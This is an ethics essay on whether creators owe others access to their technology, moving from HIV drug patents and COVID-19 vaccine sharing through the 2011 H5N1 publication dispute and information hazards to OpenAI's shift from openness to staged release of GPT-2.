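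These duties fall on states, which are supposed to regulate companies. It is uncertain how much weight the committee's reading carries. Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, calls it authoritative, but Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, point out that it is not binding. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The right may still exist, since people can have moral rights that their governments have not accepted. But given these legal limits, a patient who cites Article 15 against a company still needs a moral argument for why the company owes her anything.

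The philosopher Thomas Pogge directs his argument mainly at the governments and citizens of rich countries. He thinks they are doing harm, whereas on Singer's account they are bystanders who fail to help. Cipla was willing to sell drugs at a price that patients or donors could pay, but patent rules that rich countries had pressed on the rest of the world threatened to stop it. This is more like holding back a neighbour who is already wading into the pond. Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, so if Pogge is right, rich countries cannot excuse themselves by saying that they already give enough to charity.

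Pogge compares the present patent rules with other feasible rules, under which the drug would exist and poor patients could have it. He therefore rejects the objection that patent rules leave poor patients no worse off because nobody would have developed the drug without patents. His accusation of harm depends on whether such alternative rules exist, which is partly an empirical question.

Poor countries agreed to TRIPS, but under conditions that make their agreement a weak defense of it. 't Hoen and colleagues note that rich countries' commercial interests drove the negotiations, and that a government could not refuse TRIPS and remain in the WTO. Patients had even less say than their governments.

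### If nobody can profit from a cure

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, including failed candidates, commonly run from one billion to more than two billion dollars. Copying a pill costs far less. If rivals could copy each new drug immediately, its price would fall to the cost of making it, and the company that developed it would never recover what it spent on research. Expecting this, investors would put their money into something else.

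Once a drug exists, today's patients are better off if everyone may copy it. Stallman applies the same reasoning to software. But if governments follow this reasoning every time, investors will notice, and they will worry most about the drugs that save the most lives, because governments will be most eager to share those. A company that expects to lose its rights in the next pandemic may work on less serious conditions, such as baldness, instead.

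This harms future patients. Suppose a patent puts a drug out of reach of 100,000 people a year for 20 years. This is a terrible loss, but it ends when the patent expires. If the company never develops the drug, those 100,000 people a year and everyone who could have afforded it go without it until someone else develops it. Campaigners marched for HIV treatment in Durban in 2000, but nobody marches for a drug that was never invented, because the people it would have saved don't know who they are.

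The UN committee accepts that patents encourage research, as WTO members did at Doha. Critics of the patent system mostly argue there are ways to pay for research without keeping medicines from the poor.

The simplest reply is to charge different prices in different countries. Patients who could never pay the full price add nothing to a company's profits, so letting them have cheap drugs hardly weakens its reason to invent. This is convincing for the poorest countries, but less so for China or Brazil, which have many patients who can pay. Companies also fear that cheap drugs will be resold in expensive markets, and that voters in rich countries will ask why they pay more. The WTO's 2022 decision addressed resale by requiring governments to try to prevent re-export.

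Charging rich and poor countries different prices does nothing for diseases that mainly affect poor people. Patents do little for them either, since there is no rich market to pay for the research, and the UN committee cites these neglected diseases as a failure of the system. Governments can fund such research themselves. The US government paid roughly a billion dollars towards developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and scientists at its National Institutes of Health helped design it. When the public has already taken much of the risk, a company has a weaker claim to need high prices everywhere. But officials may choose the wrong projects to support.

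A government could instead offer a prize and pay only for success. The UN committee recommends one version, the market entry reward, which pays a company for developing a useful drug regardless of how much the company later sells. The sponsor must still decide in advance what to reward and how much to offer.

Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed the Health Impact Fund in 2008 to solve this problem. Governments would contribute at least 6 billion dollars a year. A company that registered a new drug would sell it everywhere at about the cost of making it, and for ten years would receive a share of the fund equal to the drug's share of the health gains from all registered drugs. If the drug produced 5 per cent of the gains in one year, the company would receive 300 million dollars. The company would earn as much for a poor patient's recovery as for a rich patient's. Companies could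 still choose ordinary patents and high prices.

The fund would have to measure those gains fairly, which could be hard. HIV patients, for example, take three drugs together, often from different companies, and it is not obvious how much each drug contributes. Drug development can also take more than ten years, so a company would have to trust governments to keep paying long after the politicians who promised the money had left office. Governments have not yet set up the fund at anything like the size its designers wanted.

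The incentive objection is therefore a good argument against abolishing drug patents everywhere with nothing to replace them, but it gives little reason to keep generic HIV drugs out of Malawi, where the patent holders had little to lose. A pro tanto duty to share fits both cases because it can require more of a company when sharing does little to discourage research, or when someone else will pay for the research.

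### Moderna's pledge and the South African copy

On 8 October 2020, six days after India and South Africa proposed the waiver, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. The promise gave manufacturers much of what the waiver's supporters wanted from patent law, but only for Moderna's vaccine. No other company brought a copy to market over the following year, while poor countries waited for doses.

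A patent describes an invention, but manufacturers need to know much more to produce it. Moderna's vaccine consists of mRNA, a strand of genetic instructions, inside tiny droplets of fat. Manufacturers must make the strand, mix it with the fats under closely controlled conditions and keep the result stable. They also need special equipment, scarce ingredients and trained staff, and they must convince a regulator that their version works as well as the original. Moderna did not promise to teach anyone how to do this, so its pledge was of little use to a company that could not already make mRNA vaccines. Similarly, a model's weights are of little use to someone without the computing power to run them.

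In June 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a programme in South Africa to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other developing countries to make it. WHO asked the companies with successful vaccines to help, but they did not share their methods. Scientists at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked from published information with help from university researchers. They chose to copy Moderna's vaccine partly because of the pledge, and by early February 2022 they had made it in the laboratory.

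This impressive result refutes the idea that developing countries simply lack the skill to make such vaccines. But going from a laboratory batch to millions of approved doses takes much more work, and by the time Afrigen could have produced them, the world's supply of COVID-19 vaccine exceeded demand. The programme turned to other diseases. In March 2022, Moderna promised never to enforce its COVID-19 patents against manufacturers in or supplying 92 poorer countries. South Africa was not one of them, so the new promise did not cover vaccines that Afrigen might make for South Africans.

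Generic HIV drugs spread faster because much of the capacity already existed. Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day* attributes their success to four things: companies such as Cipla that knew how to make good generics in large quantities, laws that let them do it, quality checks by WHO, and large buyers such as the Global Fund. Of these, Moderna's pledge supplied only legal permission. HIV pills are also easier to copy, because a chemist can test whether two pills contain the same compound. Indian companies could supply dozens of countries as long as the law let them export, so not every country needed its own factory.

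Whether Moderna did enough depends on what it owed. If its duty was only to avoid obstructing others, as Pogge's argument suggests, the pledge mostly fulfilled it. If it had a duty of rescue, a promise not to sue was a poor substitute for sending engineers to Cape Town. Sending them would have been a greater sacrifice, since Moderna needed its engineers to expand its own production, which was also saving lives. A company could reasonably refuse to let training slow its own supply during an emergency. That excuse is weaker once its factories are running well, and it does not justify refusing to share written instructions.

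### The Pandemic Agreement in 2026

Governments have since tried to settle the terms of sharing before the next pandemic. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left a section on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" for later. Under that section, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would receive fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments companies developed from them. The agreement cannot take effect without this section, according to Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026).

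The negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts with manufacturers, but they differ on where to keep samples and data and when a company's obligations should begin. Under the African proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. The negotiators also disagree about whether to write complete contracts into the agreement now or set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate the rest. In September, developing countries again pressed for binding contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

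Their case rests more on reciprocity than on a duty to rescue. A country that hands over a virus sample has contributed to the vaccine, so it can ask for doses as its share rather than as a gift. At the November talks, Indonesia said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic, and Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After COVID-19, it is easy to see why they want the terms in writing. But this reasoning can also be dangerous, because a country that withholds a sample until it gets a contract may delay a vaccine that everyone needs, including its own people.

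That round, the ninth, ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, said they had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan more rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

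### People who receive nothing

Vaccinating someone rarely endangers other people and usually protects them, because a person who is immune is less likely to infect them. HIV treatment also makes patients less infectious. Patients who take HIV drugs irregularly can unintentionally cause resistant strains of the virus to develop and spread, but good care and the three-in-one pills that Indian companies introduced reduce this risk. In both disputes, the main argument against sharing was about money and the research it pays for. Nobody feared that patients would use Cipla's pills to attack other people.

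With a dual-use technology, some recipients might do that. Suppose you could save the child in Singer's pond by opening a sluice gate, but the water might flood a cottage downstream. You would then have to consider the family in the cottage as well as the damage to your clothes, and the family could fairly object if you ignored them. The child would still have a claim to your help, but you would need to know how likely the flood was and whether you could reach the child some other way.

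The right to science allows for this. The UN committee calls for precaution, even without scientific certainty, when an action might threaten human life, do serious and irreversible harm, or impose harm without adequate consideration of the rights of those affected. Ordinary vaccines seldom raise this problem, but research on the diseases they prevent sometimes does, as when scientists want to publish a way to make a flu virus spread more easily.

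## The 2011 bird flu papers: when publishing puts others at risk

In 2011, two teams of scientists tried to publish research of this kind. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent a paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and both were studying H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them caught it from birds. The virus rarely passed between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily that way.

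Each team produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The results suggested that a similar virus might arise in nature and start a pandemic. Health officials needed that warning, but the papers also explained how to make the virus.

### Two decisions about the same research

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, advises the US government on research open to misuse. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the board spent five and a half weeks on the papers, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data. The government passed this request on in December, a move that CIDRAP's *US government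 urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. Officials also promised to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them to protect public health.

The board's members were frightened. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes Paul Keim, then the board's chair, as saying of Fouchier's virus, "I don't think anthrax is scary at all compared to this". WHO also feared that the new research could undermine a framework for sharing flu viruses, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012). Under the framework, which WHO's members had agreed on earlier in 2011, countries share viruses and get help with vaccines in return. A country that had handed over its samples could fairly complain if Americans then decided what it was allowed to learn from them.

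In February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again in March. According to its *Findings and Recommendations*, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

The majority thought nobody could use Fouchier's revised paper to endanger the public in the near future, because the changes it described did not appear to make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. New information about H5N1 in the wild had persuaded the majority that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose strains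 for vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding information that could save lives.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also gives the six dissenters' reasons. They thought the paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it, since the altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and officials who focused on the laboratory's mutations might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading flu before it had spread.

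Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the health secretary and the director of NIH agreed in April that the journals should publish both papers in full. Both papers appeared that year. However, the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and airborne, so they had not concluded that scientists may publish whatever they like.

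The reversal was partly for practical reasons. The December plan depended on a secure way to share the details with people who legitimately needed them, and in March the board was still asking for one. Without it, cutting the details would have kept them from both terrorists and flu researchers in Vietnam.

### Why scientists might owe the public their results

If officials know which changes let H5N1 spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from birds, pigs and patients. If they found a match, they would know to cull flocks or prepare a vaccine before the virus began to spread between people. People who live where H5N1 circulates therefore have a claim to this research much like an HIV patient's claim to generic drugs. But they need somebody to watch for the virus, which a public laboratory could do with a confidential copy of the paper.

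The norm of open science requires more than this. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, thought that a scientist must consider it "of the highest value to share your knowledge" (Satyanarayana, 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*). There are good reasons for the norm. Other scientists can find the errors in a published method, and they needn't spend years rediscovering it. Authors also can't always tell in advance who will make good use of a result, so a list of approved readers is likely to leave out someone important. Still, Satyanarayana points out that governments guard nuclear science more closely than any other field, so scientists have long lived with exceptions.

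The NSABB treated publication as a pro tanto duty, though it did not use the term. It strongly supported sharing research without restriction unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify.

Some scientists would rather not make this judgement. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, discusses the view that scientists need not morally appraise how others are likely to use their work when deciding what to study and publish. One might defend this as a division of labour in which scientists make discoveries and governments control how people use them. That is reasonable for research on steel, since the police have many chances to stop a person with a steel knife, but much less reasonable for research that a few people could use to start a pandemic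 before any government knew what they were doing.

### Research that other people may misuse

Miller and Selgelid (2008) conclude in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for misuse is great. Before the bird flu papers, scientists had published studies of an unusually deadly mousepox virus in 2001, a poliovirus built from chemicals in 2002 and a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu in 2005. All three studies had legitimate aims, but critics said that each gave terrorists a recipe.

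The terrorist would be to blame, but a scientist who published the research could share the blame. If someone left a loaded gun in a playground and a child shot somebody with it, we would hold the person who left it partly responsible. How responsible they were would depend on how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and whether they had a good reason to leave the gun there.

Publication could also lead to a pandemic by accident, without any terrorist involved. Selgelid notes that much of the alarm about the ferret experiments concerned accidents. Fouchier's laboratory took strict precautions, but well-meaning scientists who read about the work might repeat it in worse conditions, where a faulty ventilation system could let the virus escape.

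Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. In a 2011 paper he distinguished several kinds. A detailed recipe can be dangerous, but so can a general idea, such as the knowledge that something is possible. Drawing attention to a known danger can also help people who want to do harm, because they might otherwise have wasted their time on something else. By December 2011 newspapers around the world had reported that scientists could make H5N1 spread between mammals, so deleting the methods could keep only the recipe secret. That still had some value, because many people who know that something is possible cannot do it.

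Selgelid proposes eight considerations for judging this kind of research:

- how important the question is
- whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks
- whether scientists have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- whether the risks and benefits fall fairly on different people
- whether decisions reflect the values of the public
- how good the evidence is
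- whether other countries accept the research

These are matters of degree rather than strict requirements, so Selgelid places studies on a spectrum from obligatory to unacceptable. The H5N1 work addressed an important question, but few of the people it put at risk had any say in it. Selgelid reports wide agreement in the literature that the public should have more influence, since otherwise scientists impose serious risks on people who have not consented.

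### Three ways to judge a risk

Asking for everyone's consent is impossible when the risk is a pandemic, because seven billion people would each have a veto. Moral philosophers have suggested other ways to decide, and the H5N1 decision is a good test of them. To use invented numbers, suppose that publishing adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a man-made pandemic that would kill 10 million people, or 100 deaths on average. It also helps officials prevent an average of 200 deaths from natural pandemics.

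One approach is to choose the option with the least total expected harm. By this measure, publishing saves 100 lives on average, so the journals should publish. But if the chance of a man-made pandemic is 1 in 10,000, publishing causes 1,000 deaths on average and saves 200 lives, so they should not. Nobody in 2012 could tell which of these chances was closer to the truth. Much of the disagreement between the twelve and the six was about this, and better evidence could have settled that part without anyone changing their moral views.

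In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that such a calculation leaves out who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. He thinks each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. If this right had no exceptions, it would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. So Hansson allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social arrangement that benefits the person exposed. Drivers put one another at risk, but each also gets to use the roads.

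Now suppose that vaccines reach half the world in time and the other half too late. A man-made pandemic would threaten everyone equally, so publishing adds about a 1 in 70 million chance of death for each person. The 200 lives saved would all be in the half with vaccines. People there gain overall, while a woman in the other half gets only the extra risk. The total has not changed, so someone who counts expected harm would still publish. On Hansson's view, she has a complaint, and scientists should not publish until someone ensures that she will get the vaccine. The scientists could answer that we should consider medical research as a whole, which does benefit her. That answer is fair if she does benefit, but after the vaccine shortages of 2021 she might doubt it.

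Scanlon's contractualism compares the objections each person could reasonably make. Publishing adds a 1 in 70 million chance of death for the woman without vaccines, but lowers the overall risk of death for someone in the half with vaccines by about 1 in 23 million. If an objection is weaker when the harm is less likely, the person with vaccines has a stronger objection to secrecy than the woman has to publishing, so the journals may publish. But if rich countries could share their vaccines at a modest cost, the woman could reasonably reject a principle that allowed publication without sharing.

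Some contractualists refuse to discount objections in this way. If the pandemic happens, somebody will die, and they think that person's objection is to death, not to a tiny chance of it. Their view rules out publishing a dangerous method merely to advance someone's career. It does not settle the H5N1 case, because a person who dies in a natural pandemic that officials could have stopped has an equally serious objection. Objections to publishing are strongest when the harm is nearly certain and the victims are identifiable, as with fake sexual images of real people.

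All three views would favour giving the details only to flu researchers, if this could work. The woman without vaccines might still receive nothing, but she would face less risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

Fouchier and Kawaoka had used well-known techniques, and the NSABB expected other laboratories to try similar experiments. However wisely these two teams decided, others would therefore face the same decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the number of people who can release something matters so much.

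Imagine that ten groups could each publish a dangerous result. All of them want what is best for the world, and publishing would in fact do more harm than good. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and so a 90 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore 65 per cent. In general, if N groups each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

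| Groups able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Even if no group is selfish or unusually careless, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and it is likely to have made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

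The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same expert, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. Real groups read many of the same papers and share many prejudices, so the actual chance is usually somewhere between 10 per cent and the calculated figure.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of one group deciding for others. Probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a few European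 rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

People who might be in this situation can talk to one another first, though that is awkward if the information itself is the hazard. Each can also be more cautious. Before publishing, a group should ask what it would mean if everyone else who had the result had decided against publishing it. In one version of the model, a group that is the only one able to publish should do so if it estimates that the value of release is above zero. If four groups could publish, each should do so only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least its typical error.

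Or they can agree to follow a group decision even when they disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. A vote would help a great deal in the example above, because the chance that six or more of the ten groups would make the same mistake is less than 1 in 6,000.

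But a vote can also stop a release that would do good. Suppose that publishing would save lives, and each group has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If each decides for itself, at least one will almost certainly publish. If they need a majority, they will suppress the result about 83 per cent of the time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had deferred to his colleagues, the public would have waited longer for the truth. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people like him.

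Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember brave dissidents better than foolish ones. They also suggest that the vote should perhaps include everyone the decision affects. This might have helped Ellsberg, since many outsiders would have wanted him to leak the papers. They admit that in the past people may have been so deferential that a little recklessness was useful.

It makes sense to defer when a mistake would be disastrous and permanent, even if the delay may lead to deaths, as it could have with H5N1. The case for deferring is much weaker when the worst outcome is an embarrassed government. A board that advises one government may also share that government's blind spots, so its vote may not correct the government's errors, and it cannot bind a laboratory in another country.

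### American policy since 2024

In 2012 the NSABB complained that it was too late to worry about an experiment when the paper was ready for publication. American policy has since moved towards deciding which experiments to fund. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that would have required closer review of risky research on pathogens. On 5 May 2025, just before that policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*.

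A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban would probably cover the ferret experiments. An independent body must review research that might produce such an outcome, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

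The policy advises journals to consider reviewing such papers more strictly, but it does not forbid publication. It lists information hazards among the harms researchers should consider. It does not restrict most purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, so it would not stop a laboratory from releasing an AI model trained on biology, even one without safeguards.

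Deciding early avoids the dilemma of having a dangerous result and a promise to publish it, but officials must then guess what an experiment will find, and they may stop harmless ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, that this policy could turn out too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the suspended research as waiting for NIH's own rules.

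The ban applies only to federally funded research, although the government is considering how to cover privately funded research too. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, add that American limits do not bind other countries and may give rivals a chance to get ahead. This is a reason to seek international rules, but it doesn't make national ones useless. If American rules stopped five of the ten groups in the earlier example, the chance that at least one group would publish would fall from 65 per cent to 41 per cent. It would fall by less if the five that stopped were the most careful.

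## OpenAI: from a promise of openness to staged release and gpt-oss

A laboratory that keeps building better AI must decide whether to release each model, as the bird flu scientists had to decide whether to publish one set of experiments. It may want to share the early models and keep the later ones, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs, and told the public it wanted AI in everyone's hands. It now sells access to its best models and keeps their weights private.

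### The founding statement and the emails

OpenAI (2015) launched with the goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Encouragement falls short of a duty to release, since researchers could still decide not to publish.

On OpenAI's website, the statement goes on to call for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give the wording as "as is possible safely". Under that wording, withholding AI that could not be distributed safely would not break the promise. It is odd that the website's version lacks a condition that helps OpenAI's case.

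Musk later sued OpenAI, and many of the founders' emails became public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders expected exceptions to openness from the start. In June 2015, Altman proposed that they keep discussing which work to open-source and which to withhold. In November, he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

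In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court records warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and sent him a blog post making the case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the worry for his colleagues: if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

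Two months later, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a fact checker from *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever seemed likely to help the world most. For now that meant giving the research away, but later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Either way, it would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk approved this too.

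Brockman described publishing as a means to an end. If it stopped being the best means, OpenAI would have no reason to publish at all, rather than a reason that others outweighed. He promised only the benefits unconditionally. This resembles Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view that people have a claim to benefit from advanced technology but not necessarily to a copy of it.

Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests a less flattering motive for openness. Many AI researchers wanted to publish, and OpenAI could not match Google's salaries. Outsiders gain just as much from a paper published to attract staff, but they can't count on the laboratory to keep publishing, because it may find other ways to recruit.

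OpenAI's tax returns show how its public commitments changed. American non-profits must describe their mission each year, and the tax authority can use this to judge whether they deserve their exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's filings in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In the filing for 2016, OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped this phrase in 2018. In the filing for 2024, the mission is a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it mentions neither openness nor safety.

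### What Bostrom thought openness would do

Nick Bostrom, whose work on information hazards came up in the bird flu dispute, examined the strategy Sutskever had described. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asks whether more openness would be good for the world, and finds that it depends on what a laboratory shares and when:

| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's assessment |
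|---|---|
| Algorithms, scientific findings and source code | Good in the near term, but could tighten a race to build advanced AI |
| Data | Much the same, with the added problem of users' privacy |
| Safety techniques | Good, if sharing them does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify a race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

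When he writes simply of "openness", he means publishing code, algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible.

He thinks nearly any increase in openness is desirable in the short term, because one person's use of software or an idea doesn't leave less for others. He expects the benefit to be small because AI researchers in 2017 already published so much. Over a few years, laboratories might invest less if they could not profit from their discoveries, as drug companies say they would without patents. But they would still have some reasons to invest. A company that publishes an idea still has a head start in using it, and may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it invents a better way to reach its own ore. Publishing also attracts talented researchers, who want to build a reputation.

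Bostrom distinguishes a single laboratory's decision to be more open from a general rule or cultural norm that pushes every laboratory to be more open. He thinks the single decision would probably speed up progress, but he can't tell whether the general rule would, because it could reduce everyone's incentive to invest. A duty to release that all laboratories took seriously would be such a norm. Evidence that the world gained when one laboratory gave something away therefore does not show that it would gain if all of them had to.

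His main worry is the long term, when laboratories may be close to building AI far more capable than people. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leading laboratory needs six months to make sure its system is safe. With a 12-month lead gained through secrecy, it can do this work and still finish first. But if openness has cut its lead to two months, a rival that skips the work will finish four months ahead. A rival can also overtake it if safety measures make its system slower or less capable. The more laboratories there are near the front, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, just as a mistaken release is more likely when more groups are able to make it.

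Brockman's draft for *Wired* gave the common reply that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any bad one in check. Bostrom doubts this, because competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Openness might also lead laboratories to build on the same code, which could give all their systems the same flaw.

He does see advantages in openness. A laboratory can fool itself more easily about its system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. Safety work may therefore gain the most from outside criticism. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But a laboratory can get much of the outside criticism by sharing its safety methods and plans, without publishing the system.

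### Present people and future generations

Bostrom thinks that whether openness is good in the long term may depend on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of humanity dies each year. If very advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, people alive today have a strong interest in getting it soon, and openness might bring it sooner. People not yet born need humanity to survive but do not need AI soon, so for them the most important effect of openness is on the risk of extinction.

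Suppose, using invented numbers, that openness brings this AI one year earlier and so saves 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. It also tightens the race, which raises the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. For people alive today, that is an expected loss of 40 million lives, so openness is worth the risk. Now suppose that 800 billion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The same half a percentage point adds an expected loss of 4 billion lives, and openness seems to do far more harm than good.

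Openness does not always benefit people alive today, though. Bostrom expects it to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. If it brought the AI one month earlier instead of a year, it would save about 7 million people, fewer than the 40 million who would die because of it. People alive today might still favour a closer race because it makes them more likely to get some share of the benefits. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed small share of an enormous fortune to a slim chance of all of it.

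The drug patent dispute also set the interests of present people against those of future people. But future patients needed companies to keep inventing drugs, whereas future people may need AI laboratories to slow down. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist will give their interests less weight than Bostrom's time-neutral calculation does, and will find the case for openness stronger.

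Bostrom's argument is mainly about publishing methods and does not treat trained weights separately. Weights give a rival a working system to study and adapt, but not the training methods or computing power to build the next one. Releasing them therefore probably narrows the gap between competitors less than publishing everything would. Releasing weights does more to help people who only want to use the system, including those who want to misuse it.

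### GPT-2, 2019

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI told the public what Sutskever had told his colleagues. It still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence could leave no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building it before OpenAI did.

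OpenAI tried out the new policy on GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and had learned from about 8 million web pages. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model in a paper but published only a much smaller version. It was afraid that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It published the rest in stages over nine months:

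| Date in 2019 | Largest version available |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Because publication is irreversible, a developer can stage a release to see what people do with a weak version before deciding whether to release a stronger one. OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and hate, and gave the larger versions to a few universities to study. Staged release works if misuse grows gradually with the size of the model. If a model became dangerous only above a certain size, observing the smaller versions would not reveal the danger.

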